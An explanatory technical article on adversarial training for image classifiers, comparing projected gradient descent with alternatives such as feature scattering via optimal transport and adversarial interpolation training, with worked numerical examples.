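# Alternatives to Projected Gradient Descent for Generating Attacks in Adversarial Training

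## What does the inner step of adversarial training do, and why replace PGD?

Adversarial training makes neural networks, above all image classifiers, harder to fool. During training, a search procedure alters each input slightly to make the network do badly on it, and the network then learns from the altered input with its correct label. The usual search procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps, each in a direction that raises the network's error. Researchers have also proposed searches with goals other than raising error. Some push images apart or together in the network's internal representation, while others blend pairs of images or disturb the hidden layers.

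### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found changes, barely visible to a person, that made an image-recognition network label a set of randomly chosen pictures as ostriches. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size caused all of them to be misclassified.

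Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and sums the results. If every input shifts by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε = 8/255, the sum grows by about 96 times m, though each number changes by only about 3% of its range. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out.

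The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. Most work on adversarial training measures it in the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest single change, so no pixel value may move by more than ε, but all of them may move at once. The allowed images fill a small cube around the original. Goodfellow and colleagues justified such a limit by the precision of digital images. A picture stored with 256 brightness levels discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. The customary budget of 8/255 is eight times larger, and Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, argue that conventional budgets are too large to assume that nobody can see the change.

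### From logits to loss

For each image, a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. In this example, the loss is about 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is.

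Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attack instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

Some of the alternatives to PGD soften the labels as well as altering the images. With ordinary labels, cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the correct logit exceeds the others by an infinite margin, so training keeps widening the gap. Label smoothing counters this by moving part of the target probability from the true class to the others. With K classes and a smoothing weight s, the target becomes 1 − s + s/K for the true class and s/K for every other class, or 0.91 and 0.01 for ten classes and s = 0.1. A very large gap then raises the loss, because it drives the other classes' probabilities below their targets.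 *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced the technique for ordinary image classification, where it cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Write θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. Training then seeks

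min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The part in square brackets is the inner maximisation, which finds the allowed change to one image that raises the loss most under the current weights. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the program freezes the weights, searches for perturbations, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and then discards the perturbations because the next update would make them out of date.

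If the inner search found the exact maximum loss and that loss were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on those images. Real searches are inexact and can underestimate the maximum, so a weak search makes the network look safer than it is and leaves training little to correct.

Updating the weights at the worst perturbation can lower the worst-case loss, even though a different perturbation may be the worst after the update. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, by which the negative of the weight gradient at the maximising perturbation is also a descent direction for the maximum loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

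### One step or several

The cheapest inner search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM treats the loss as linear, so it moves every pixel as far as the budget allows in whichever direction raises the loss, and only the sign of each gradient entry matters. For logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, this assumption holds and FGSM finds the exact worst case.

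A one-dimensional example shows how FGSM can fail when the loss is curved. Let δ be a number between −1 and 1, so that ε = 1, and let L(δ) = 2δ − 3δ² be the change in loss that δ causes. The slope is 2 − 6δ, which equals 2 at the clean input, δ = 0, so FGSM moves up by the whole budget to δ = 1. There the loss changes by 2 − 3 = −1, so the attack has made the input easier. The step overshot the true maximum, an increase of 1/3 at δ = 1/3.

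PGD takes the same kind of step, but a smaller one, and looks at the slope again each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. (The method is called descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) In the example, with α = 0.25, the first step from 0 reaches δ = 0.25 and a loss of 0.3125. The slope there is still positive, so the second step moves to 0.5, where the loss is 0.25 and the slope is negative. The third step returns to 0.25, and the search then alternates between these two points. Its best loss, 0.3125, is close to the maximum of 1/3. The projection changes nothing in this example because the peak lies well inside the range. If the loss were 2δ, which keeps rising, the fifth step would reach 1.25 and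 the projection would move it back to 1.

PGD usually starts from a random point in the allowed cube instead of the clean image. Starting at δ = −0.6, the search passes through −0.35, −0.1 and 0.15 to reach 0.4, where the loss is 0.32. The random start changes little in one dimension, but in thousands of dimensions the loss has many separate peaks, so a new start each time an image is used exposes the network to different ones.

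For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each and a budget of 8. Seven such steps cover 14 levels, nearly the full width of the cube, so an unlucky start need not decide the outcome. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. To check whether PGD was missing much worse perturbations, they ran it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses than PGD does. They acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist that gradient methods do not find.

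*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes PGD as the default choice for adversarial training, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls adversarial training the dominant defence. Johnson and Rim explain that min-max training has lasted because it has consistently withstood attacks designed to break it, while most other defences have not.

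### How one-step training fails

Training with FGSM at large budgets often ends in catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and can exceed accuracy on clean images. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) examined a network that had overfitted this way after training at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was high at a step of 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. The one-dimensional example shows the same pattern, with a low loss at the full step used in training and a peak at a smaller step that training does not test.

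Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had already explained why the training objective permits this. When a single step stands in for the inner maximum, training can lower the loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or its loss surface can become so curved near each image that the single step produces a harmless perturbation. They found the second outcome in a large network after one-step training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger than before but no longer gave useful directions for an attack.

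This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list symptoms of masking, including one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones and attacks without access to the model's gradients outperforming attacks that have it. They found no sign that PGD-based adversarial training relies on masking. Masking varies in degree, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes ways to measure it.

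### Optimiser and objective

Any inner search combines an objective, the quantity to be increased, with an optimiser, the procedure for increasing it. In standard adversarial training, the objective is the cross-entropy loss on the true label, and the optimiser is PGD, with its step size, number of steps and starting point. People often use "PGD" to mean both, and then mistake arguments against one for arguments against the other.

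*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that either part can fail by itself in attacks on already trained models. The optimiser's weakness is its fixed step size. In the one-dimensional example, PGD alternated indefinitely between 0.25 and 0.5. Halving the step at 0.25 would have moved it to 0.375, where the loss is 0.328. The paper's replacement for PGD, Auto-PGD, halves its step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.

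The weakness of the cross-entropy objective is that its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. When the probability of the true class is almost 1, the gradient is almost 0, and floating-point rounding can make it exactly 0. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients had vanished at almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. They then divided all the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's predictions, and the same PGD attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Extra steps would not have had this effect, because PGD had almost no gradient to follow.

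Their tests on 43 models allow a rough comparison of the two faults. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The best fixed-step version of PGD on cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Switching to the adaptive optimiser lowered this to 54.00%, while keeping the fixed steps and switching the objective to the gap between the highest wrong logit and the true one lowered it to 50.42%. Changing the objective made the larger difference, although some of the models masked their gradients, which inflates that difference. An objective that works well for testing a model also may not work well for training it. Croce and Hein later built these improvements into AutoAttack, now a standard test of robustness.

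### Four reasons for replacing PGD

Critics of PGD agree that it takes too much computation. Each PGD step needs its own gradient computation, so training with K steps takes roughly K times as much computation as ordinary training. The extra computation comes from the optimiser. Maximising a different objective for the same K steps would take at least as much, so changing the objective saves time only if the new one needs fewer steps. Much of the work on reducing computation therefore keeps the same objective. Johnson and Rim describe methods that reuse gradient computations between updates and others that cut the number of steps, usually to one, and then correct the resulting instability. Other methods drop the search and penalise the steepness or curvature of the loss directly. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* questions whether every training image needs the full search.

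*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) raises the other three complaints and proposes one of the main alternatives.

One of them is label leaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and found that it was more accurate on attacked images (88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%), at a perturbation budget of 8 brightness levels. They attribute this to FGSM's simple, predictable rule for computing the perturbation from the true label, which lets the network learn to read the label from the perturbation instead of the picture. When they trained and tested with a one-step attack aimed at the class the network rated least likely, which doesn't use the true label, the anomaly disappeared, with accuracy of 73.4% on attacked images and 77.3%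 on clean ones.

Both parts of the search contribute to label leaking, since the objective puts the label into the perturbation and the single step makes the pattern easy to read. But Kurakin and colleagues also report that the effect vanishes with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied. Zhang and Wang do not dispute that more steps help, but they object that more steps take more time and that aiming at wrong classes does not fully remove the leak. Label leaking is therefore a strong argument against FGSM, but against PGD with several steps it mostly repeats the objection about computing time.

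Another criticism of PGD is that it attacks each example in isolation. The total loss of a batch is a sum with one term per image, so the gradient with respect to one image's pixels does not depend on the other images, except through network layers that normalise over the batch. The search therefore does not use the images' positions relative to one another. Zhang and Wang argue that this wastes information that could improve both the attack and the training. The problem comes entirely from the objective, since any optimiser maximising such a sum would treat the images separately. Like PGD, their method starts at a random point, steps along the sign of a gradient and projects back into the cube, but it increases a distance between the whole clean batch and the whole perturbed batch. They note that replacing this distance with a sum of ordinary losses gives conventional adversarial training.

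Raising the loss on the true label pushes an image towards the current decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's answer switches from one class to another. Zhang and Wang's remaining complaint is that if all images move this way, the training data lose their natural arrangement and other directions that matter for robustness go unexplored. This too is a criticism of the objective, and a better optimiser would make the problem worse. Their support for it is a geometric argument and an illustration with points in a plane.

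Two points count against this view. Errors begin at the decision boundary, so training against the worst case has to search there, and the boundary moves with every update. Mądry and colleagues also compared the loss peaks that PGD reached from different random starts around the same image. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other and about as far apart as random points in the cube of allowed perturbations, so PGD does not push an image along a single path. However, they compared the perturbations in pixel space, and perturbations that differ there may still move an image the same way in the network's internal representation, where Zhang and Wang locate the problem.

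Changing the inner objective also gives up the min-max structure. In the min-max formulation, the inner search raises the same loss that the outer step lowers, and Danskin's theorem depends on that match. With a different inner objective, the problem becomes a more general one with two separate objectives, as Zhang and Wang acknowledge of their own method. The perturbed images still lie within the budget, and training on them may still help. But a low training loss then shows only that the network performs well on the images this search produces, and testing is needed to find out how close those images are to the worst case.

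## How does feature scattering create its perturbations?

Zhang and Wang's feature scattering searches for perturbations that move a batch of images away from the clean batch. It measures the distance between the two batches in the network's outputs, without using labels. Labels are used only when the network trains on the perturbed images.

The motivation for feature scattering is geometric. Natural images fill only a thin region of all possible pixel combinations, which researchers picture as a curved surface, or manifold. The method's project page, *Feature Scattering Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019), describes two ways in which label-guided attacks distort this surface. They tilt it where the decision boundary is close to the data, and shrink it where the boundary is further away, by drawing the points towards the boundary. Scattering is meant to disturb the arrangement of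 neighbouring images without aiming at the boundary. Zhang and Wang expect it to be more effective than random noise, because it uses the structure of the batch, and less restricted than an attack that follows the labels.

One training step on a batch of n images runs as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the network and compute the features of the clean images.
2. Add uniform random noise of up to ε to every pixel and compute the features of the noisy images.
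3. Find the cheapest way to match the clean features with the noisy ones.
4. Compute the gradient of the matching cost with respect to the noisy pixels, move each pixel along the gradient's sign, and project the result back into the allowed cube.
5. Update the real network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed images.

### The features and the cost

"Features" could refer to the outputs of any layer, but Zhang and Wang use the logits, the outputs just before the softmax, so a CIFAR-10 image becomes a point with ten coordinates. Zhang's official implementation on GitHub does the same. Its networks return both the logits and a second set of features, but the attack code in *attack_methods.py* uses only the logits to compute the distance.

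The cost of matching clean image i with perturbed image j is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features:

Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos( f(xᵢ), f(x′ⱼ) ).

The cosine distance is 0 when the two feature vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. Zhang and Wang chose the cosine because it ignores the vectors' lengths and so adds no scale to tune. They regard both the cosine and the logits as design choices, and other distances or layers would fit the same framework.

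The cosine distance between logits does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant, so unlike the gradient of cross-entropy, its gradient does not fade as the network grows more confident. However, the distance does change when a constant is added to all the logits, even though this has no effect on the softmax probabilities. For example, moving the logits from 3, 1 and 0 to 13, 11 and 10 gives a distance of about 0.2 but leaves the probabilities the same. Part of any increase in the distance may therefore have nothing to do with the prediction.

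### Matching one batch with another

To compare whole batches, Zhang and Wang treat each as a discrete distribution: n points, each with a weight of 1/n. (Their notation allows unequal weights, which could express prior knowledge about the images, but they use equal ones.) A transport plan T is an n-by-n table of non-negative numbers, in which Tᵢⱼ is the amount of weight that goes from clean image i to perturbed image j. Every row and every column must add up to 1/n, so that all the weight leaves the clean batch and all of it arrives. The optimal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest such plan:

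D = min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

The transport plan may split an image's weight among several partners. But when both batches have n equally weighted points, at least one optimal plan is a one-to-one matching, so allowing splits never lowers the minimum transport cost.

Suppose a batch has two images with clean features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and perturbation moves the first image's features to (0.6, 0.8) and the second's to (0.8, 0.6). Each perturbed image is then at a cosine distance of 0.4 from its own clean version and 0.2 from the other image's. Optimal transport therefore matches each perturbed image with the other image's clean version, which gives an average distance of 0.2, so D = 0.2.

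### Sinkhorn's algorithm

A batch of 60 images allows about 10⁸² one-to-one matchings. Exact solvers find the best without trying them all, but Zhang and Wang use Sinkhorn's algorithm, an approximate method built from simple operations on tables that suit graphics processors. It solves a slightly different problem:

min over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ log Tᵢⱼ.

The added term is lowest when the plan spreads its weight evenly, and λ sets how much the term contributes to the objective. The solution always has the form Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−Cᵢⱼ/λ) · bⱼ, so solving for T only requires finding the n row factors aᵢ and the n column factors bⱼ.

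The matching library pygmtools implements the procedure in two stages. It first divides each score by a temperature and exponentiates the result. Here the scores are the negative costs and the temperature is λ. It then alternates between dividing each column by its sum and dividing each row by its sum. Suppose the exponentials are 4 and 1 in the first row and 2 and 3 in the second. Dividing each row by its sum gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), with column sums of 1.2 and 0.8. After the columns are corrected, the rows no longer sum to 1, and correcting the rows again leaves column sums of about 1.035 and 0.965. Each round brings both sets of sums closer to 1. Finally, dividing every entry by n turns the table into a transport plan.

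Zhang and Wang set λ to 0.01. In the two-image example, this leaves about two billionths of each image's weight on its own clean version, so the plan is practically the exact swap. With λ = 0.1, about 12% would stay there and the transport cost would rise from 0.2 to 0.224. With λ = 1, 45% would stay, which is close to an even split. According to the documentation for a similar routine, ThinkMatch's *src.lap solvers.sinkhorn.Sinkhorn*, a small value brings the result closer to a one-to-one matching but slows convergence and makes the arithmetic less stable.

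The instability comes from the exponentials. With a cost of 2 and λ = 0.01, the exponential is e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Programs avoid this by working with logarithms throughout. *FlashSinkhorn* (2026) shows that for squared distances the logarithmic updates perform the same normalisation as the attention layers of language models, and uses this to speed them up. The result also applies to the cosine cost, since the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine cost. The speedup matters mainly for large sets of points, but a batch of 60 needs only 3,600 costs.

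Even with λ = 0.01, the plan can match a perturbed image to several clean images in a real batch. Sixty CIFAR-10 images include about six from each class, and a trained network tends to give images of one class logits that point in similar directions. Two vectors about 8 degrees apart have a cosine cost of 0.01, equal to λ. If the logits of several clean images are closer together than that, the plan will spread a perturbed image's weight over all of them.

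### From the plan to the pixels

Once T is known, the distance takes a simpler form. Write f̂ᵢ for the clean features of image i scaled to length 1, and f̂′ⱼ for the perturbed features of image j scaled the same way. Then

D = 1 − Σⱼ f̂′ⱼ · mⱼ, where mⱼ = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ f̂ᵢ.

The vector mⱼ is a weighted sum of the clean features that the plan matches with perturbed image j. Increasing D turns the features of perturbed image j away from mⱼ, and the other images in the batch affect the attack on image j only through mⱼ. Layers that normalise over the batch do not add another dependence, because *attack_methods.py* runs the frozen copy in evaluation mode, where those layers use stored averages.

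The plan T depends on the perturbed images, because moving their features changes the costs. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper understood the algorithm to compute T first and then treat it as a constant when taking the gradient, and Zhang and Wang confirmed this. The attack file is consistent with that reading but does not confirm it on its own, because it passes both sets of logits to a function in another file and takes the gradient of the cost that function returns.

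*A Unified Framework for Implicit Sinkhorn Differentiation* (Eisenberger, 2022) compares two methods that do account for the plan's dependence. Automatic differentiation goes through all of Sinkhorn's iterations, while implicit differentiation works from the equations that the finished plan satisfies. Feature scattering loses little by using neither. D is a minimum over plans, so Danskin's theorem gives its exact gradient with the best plan held constant, provided that only one plan is best. Sinkhorn's plan is not exactly the best one, so the neglected part of the gradient is not exactly zero, but with λ = 0.01 it matters only where two matchings are almost equally good.

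### Why the search needs a random start

FGSM can start from the clean image because the loss usually has a slope there, but the transport distance D is flat at that point, so feature scattering first adds random noise to move off it. Before any perturbation, every image matches its own copy perfectly, so D is at its minimum of 0, where a smooth function has zero gradient. If the features turn by an angle θ, the distance between an image and its copy is 1 − cos θ, with a slope of sin θ, which is 0 at θ = 0. The sign of the gradient is then also 0, so the pixels would not move. (Sinkhorn's blurring can leave a small gradient from close neighbours in the batch, but none from the image's own match.)

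The noise also determines where the step leads, as a short calculation shows for an image that the plan matches with itself. Let u be the noise and J the table of derivatives of the logits f with respect to the pixels, so that the logits shift by about Ju. Let P remove the part of that shift along f itself, which changes the length of the vector but not its direction. For small shifts, the cost is about |PJu|² / (2|f|²), and its gradient is

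JᵀPJu / |f|².

Multiplying the noise u by JᵀPJ enlarges the components that most affect the direction of the logits and shrinks the rest. This supports Zhang and Wang's expectation that scattering does more than random noise.

The same formula implies a weakness that they do not derive. Replacing u with −u reverses the gradient and therefore the whole perturbation. If the network is nearly linear around the image and one of these perturbations raises the loss on the true label, the other lowers it by about the same amount. Scattering should then make the image easier to classify about as often as it makes it harder, whereas an FGSM step, under the same assumption, always makes it harder. This balance helps against label leaking, because no fixed pattern in the perturbation corresponds to the true class, but it also weakens the attack. Networks are considerably nonlinear within a budget of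 8/255, so in practice the two changes in loss need not cancel.

Zhang and Wang take a single step of size ε. If a pixel's starting noise has the same sign as the step, the projection cuts off the excess and the pixel ends exactly at the limit of the budget. Otherwise, it ends somewhere between its clean value and the limit. Unless pixels reach pure black or white first, on average half of them use the whole budget and the mean change is three-quarters of ε, or 6 of the 8 allowed brightness levels. Their code stores pixel values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as usual, so 8/255 on the usual scale is 16/255 in the code.

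### When images trade places

The two-image example has a further consequence. What follows is reasoning from the definitions, not a finding of Zhang and Wang's. Let each image's features rotate towards the other's clean features by the same angle:

| Rotation | Average cost, each image matched with itself | Optimal transport distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 45° | 0.29 | 0.29 |
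| 53° | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 |

At 90 degrees, the two images have swapped features. If the features are logits, the classifier now gets both images wrong, the most an attack could achieve, yet the transport distance is the same as with no attack. Beyond 45 degrees, the gradient points backwards. At 53 degrees, as in the earlier example, the plan matches the first image with the second image's clean features, and moving away from those takes the first image back towards its own clean features.

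If the features instead rotate the opposite way, to (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), swapping the matches would increase the distance. Each image therefore keeps its own match, and the distance is 0.4. Both images are still classified correctly because the correct class still has the larger logit. The objective is thus twice as high for this change, which causes no errors, as for the equally large one that causes two.

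The effect depends on the moves cancelling out. If only the first image crosses over, to (0, 1), no other matching gives a smaller distance than the 0.5 from matching each image with itself. Optimal transport measures how far the batch as a whole has shifted, so an exchange between two classes, unlike a one-way movement, adds little to the distance.

The number of steps also limits the effect. Feature scattering computes its plan once, after adding random noise and before taking its only gradient step. At that point, most perturbed images probably still lie nearest to their own clean features or to those of other images in their class. Any exchanges between classes caused by the gradient step happen too late to change the matching. They would matter more in a version with many steps, where the plan could be recomputed as images crossed between classes.

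### True labels, heavily smoothed

After the attack, the code discards the transport plan and feeds the perturbed images to the network being trained. It then updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the true labels, with label smoothing of 0.5. This smoothing leaves the true class with only about half the target probability, so the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by a little over 2. With the more usual smoothing of 0.1, that gap would be about 4.5.

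A reviewer of Zhang and Wang said this value was large and that they had not seen one like it in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Wang replied that they had picked 0.5 without tuning it, and that the method needs smoothing because scattering spreads out the features, so the labels should be spread out too, much as in mixup. Their results support this, since without smoothing the network's accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack fell from 68.4% to 35.3%, below the 44.8% of a network trained with PGD. The perturbations alone therefore do not explain the method's reported results. Whether those results are reliable under stronger attacks is a separate question.

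The remaining settings are a perturbation budget of 8/255, a batch size of 60 and 200 epochs of training. Larger batches did not improve results, and smaller ones did worse.

### Two objectives instead of one

Written as an optimisation problem, feature scattering has the form

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where the batch x′ maximises D(x, x′) within the budget.

This is a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimisation problem is an input to another. Min-max training is the special case in which both levels optimise the same quantity.

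The difference affects the weight update. Changing the weights alters the loss directly, and also indirectly, because the search will find different perturbations for the new weights. In a min-max problem, the indirect effect is zero to first order because the perturbation already maximises the loss. In a bilevel problem the indirect effect remains, but the code for feature scattering leaves it out by treating the perturbed images as fixed inputs.

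A contrived example with one weight θ and one perturbation δ shows what can go wrong. Suppose the loss is (2δ − θ)² and the inner objective makes the search always return δ = θ. At θ = 1, the loss is 1. With δ fixed at 1, raising θ to 1.1 lowers the loss to 0.81. But the next search returns δ = 1.1, which raises the loss to 1.21. Each update lowers the loss on the current perturbation, but the loss ends up higher than before once the search finds the next one. Nothing suggests that feature scattering behaves this badly in practice, but Danskin's theorem does not rule it out, because its guarantee applies to an ideal min-max problem.

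### Does it regularise the whole batch?

Zhang and Wang also offer a theoretical reason why scattering might help. They argue that it amounts to minimising the ordinary loss on clean images plus a regulariser (a penalty that discourages certain solutions) that depends jointly on all the inputs in a batch.

A first-order approximation makes the idea concrete. If δᵢ is the perturbation of image i and gᵢ the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels, the loss on the perturbed image is about

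L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + δᵢ · gᵢ.

For FGSM, δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ, so the added term is ε times the sum of the absolute values in gᵢ. This term penalises steep losses for each image separately. For feature scattering, δᵢ depends on mᵢ, which can contain the clean features of other images, so the penalty on one image can change when another image in the batch changes. The penalty can also be negative, because the perturbation does not always raise the loss.

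An early version of Zhang and Wang's paper stated the claim as a theorem. The area chair who oversaw the paper's NeurIPS reviews reported that the reviewers had agreed the theorem was meaningless and should be removed. Any training objective equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty if the penalty is defined as the difference between the two. The theorem also did not formally define "coupled", and adding a tiny term that depends on several images would make any penalty coupled without affecting training. The final version still makes the argument.

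The objection about arbitrary penalties doesn't apply to the first-order approximation, which specifies the penalty, but the objection about size still does. If Sinkhorn's plan matches every image with itself, mᵢ contains only that image's own clean features and the coupling disappears. The strength of the coupling therefore depends on how often the plan matches an image with other images. A reviewer of Zhang and Wang's paper observed that the method combines two separate ideas, an attack that uses no labels and a link between the perturbations of different images. Zhang and Wang tested a variant that matches each image with itself, which keeps the label-free attack but removes the link.

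## How does adversarial interpolation training create its images and labels?

Adversarial interpolation training gives every image a partner from the same batch and changes the image so that its features move towards the partner's. Feature scattering, by contrast, links two images only where its transport plan matches them. Zhang and Xu proposed the method in *Adversarial Interpolation Training* (2019), two months after the feature scattering paper, and Haichao Zhang is an author of both. The method also changes the training label, in a direction that seems counterintuitive at first.

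The official release, *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*, includes a CIFAR-10 network trained this way and a script for attacking it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks from AutoAttack later cut the method's measured robustness drastically. The method is now more interesting for its design than for its strength as a defence.

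### One step towards another image

A training step on a batch runs as follows:

1. Give each image x a partner x′ by reversing the order of the batch, so that the first image goes with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.
2. Add uniform random noise of up to ε to every pixel of x. Call the result x⁰.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the features of x⁰ and those of the clean partner.
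4. Take one step of size ε that reduces this distance, and project the result back into the allowed cube around x.
5. Replace the label of x with an altered one, and update the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the new image and label.

In symbols, with f for the features, the new image is

x̃ = Π( x⁰ − ε · sign(∇ₓ[1 − cos(f(x⁰), f(x′))]) ).

The minus sign before ε makes this a descent step, since the goal is to reduce the distance. The features are hidden activations, apparently from the last layer before the logits, whereas feature scattering uses the logits themselves.

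Training programs shuffle the data, so reversing a batch effectively pairs its images at random, and each image is paired with a new one in each epoch. The pairing doesn't depend on class, so with ten equally common classes, about one pair in ten shares a class. For those pairs, the step moves an image towards another of the same class, such as a cat towards another cat.

Adversarial interpolation does not mix the partner's pixels into the new image. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 in x and 200 in x′. Mixup with equal weights would set it to 150, while adversarial interpolation with a budget of 8 levels keeps it between 92 and 108. It may well darken the pixel even though the partner is brighter there, because the sign of the gradient depends on how the pixel affects the features, not on which image is brighter. To stay within the same budget where one image is black and the other white,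 a pixel blend could give the partner a weight of at most 8/255, or about 3%.

The "interpolation" therefore happens only in feature space, and its extent isn't set in advance. Mixup uses a mixing weight to fix where the new image lies between the two old ones. Here the step uses the full perturbation budget, and how far the features move depends on the network. In an undefended network, they may move most of the way to the partner's features. As training makes the features less sensitive to small pixel changes, the same step moves them less.

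### Away from a batch, towards an example, towards a class

Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation both use random noise, one gradient step of size ε, and a cosine distance between features. They differ in which features they compare and in whether the step increases or reduces the distance.

Feature scattering needs a random start, but adversarial interpolation could start its search from the clean image. The cosine distance has zero gradient only where two feature vectors point in the same or exactly opposite directions, and those of an image and a random partner rarely do. Interpolation still adds noise to the starting image, to make the perturbations less predictable.

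In interpolation, the gradient depends mainly on where the partner lies, and reversing the noise leaves its direction almost unchanged, whereas in scattering the noise determines the direction of the step. If the partner belongs to another class, the step pushes the image towards features that the network associates with that class. This ought to raise the loss more reliably than scattering does, though a step towards a partner of the same class may lower the loss.

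The two objectives also differ when images exchange features. Adversarial interpolation training pairs images by reversing the batch, so the first image moves towards the last and the last moves towards the first. If they exchange features completely, the interpolation distance falls to zero, the best result the search can reach, while the transport distance in feature scattering is unaffected by the exchange.

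A targeted PGD attack is the closer relative. It picks a wrong class t and takes steps that lower the cross-entropy loss on t instead of raising the loss on the true class. In most classifiers, the final layer computes the logit of class k by multiplying the last hidden features by a weight vector wₖ. If pₖ is the current probability of class k, the targeted attack tries to move those features along

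wₜ − Σₖ pₖwₖ.

The targeted attack's direction depends only on the image's current predictions and on t, so a given picture of a cat has one direction towards "dog". Adversarial interpolation has a different direction for every picture of a dog, since each has its own features. It also aims at a particular point on the unit sphere of features, while the targeted attack can succeed anywhere the network predicts "dog" with high confidence.

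The benefit of the extra variety is less clear. Zhang and Wang argue in the feature scattering paper that different adversarial examples occupy much the same regions, so attacks guided only by labels will crowd into the part they share. Aiming at many individual examples should spread the training images more widely. But a random partner is a poor guide to the nearest decision boundary. A cat image may lie close to "dog" and far from "truck", and because the pairing ignores this, a step towards a truck may leave the image well inside the cat region.

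### A label that moves away from the partner

Someone who knows mixup would expect the new label to move towards the partner's. *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training* describes mixup as combining pairs of images and their labels with linear weights, so half a dog in the image earns half a dog in the label. Zhang and Xu do the reverse. Write y and y′ for the labels of the image and its partner, each as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, K for the number of classes and η for the label budget. The altered label is

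ỹ = (1 − η) · y + η · (1 − y′)/(K − 1).

The second term spreads its weight evenly over every class except the partner's.

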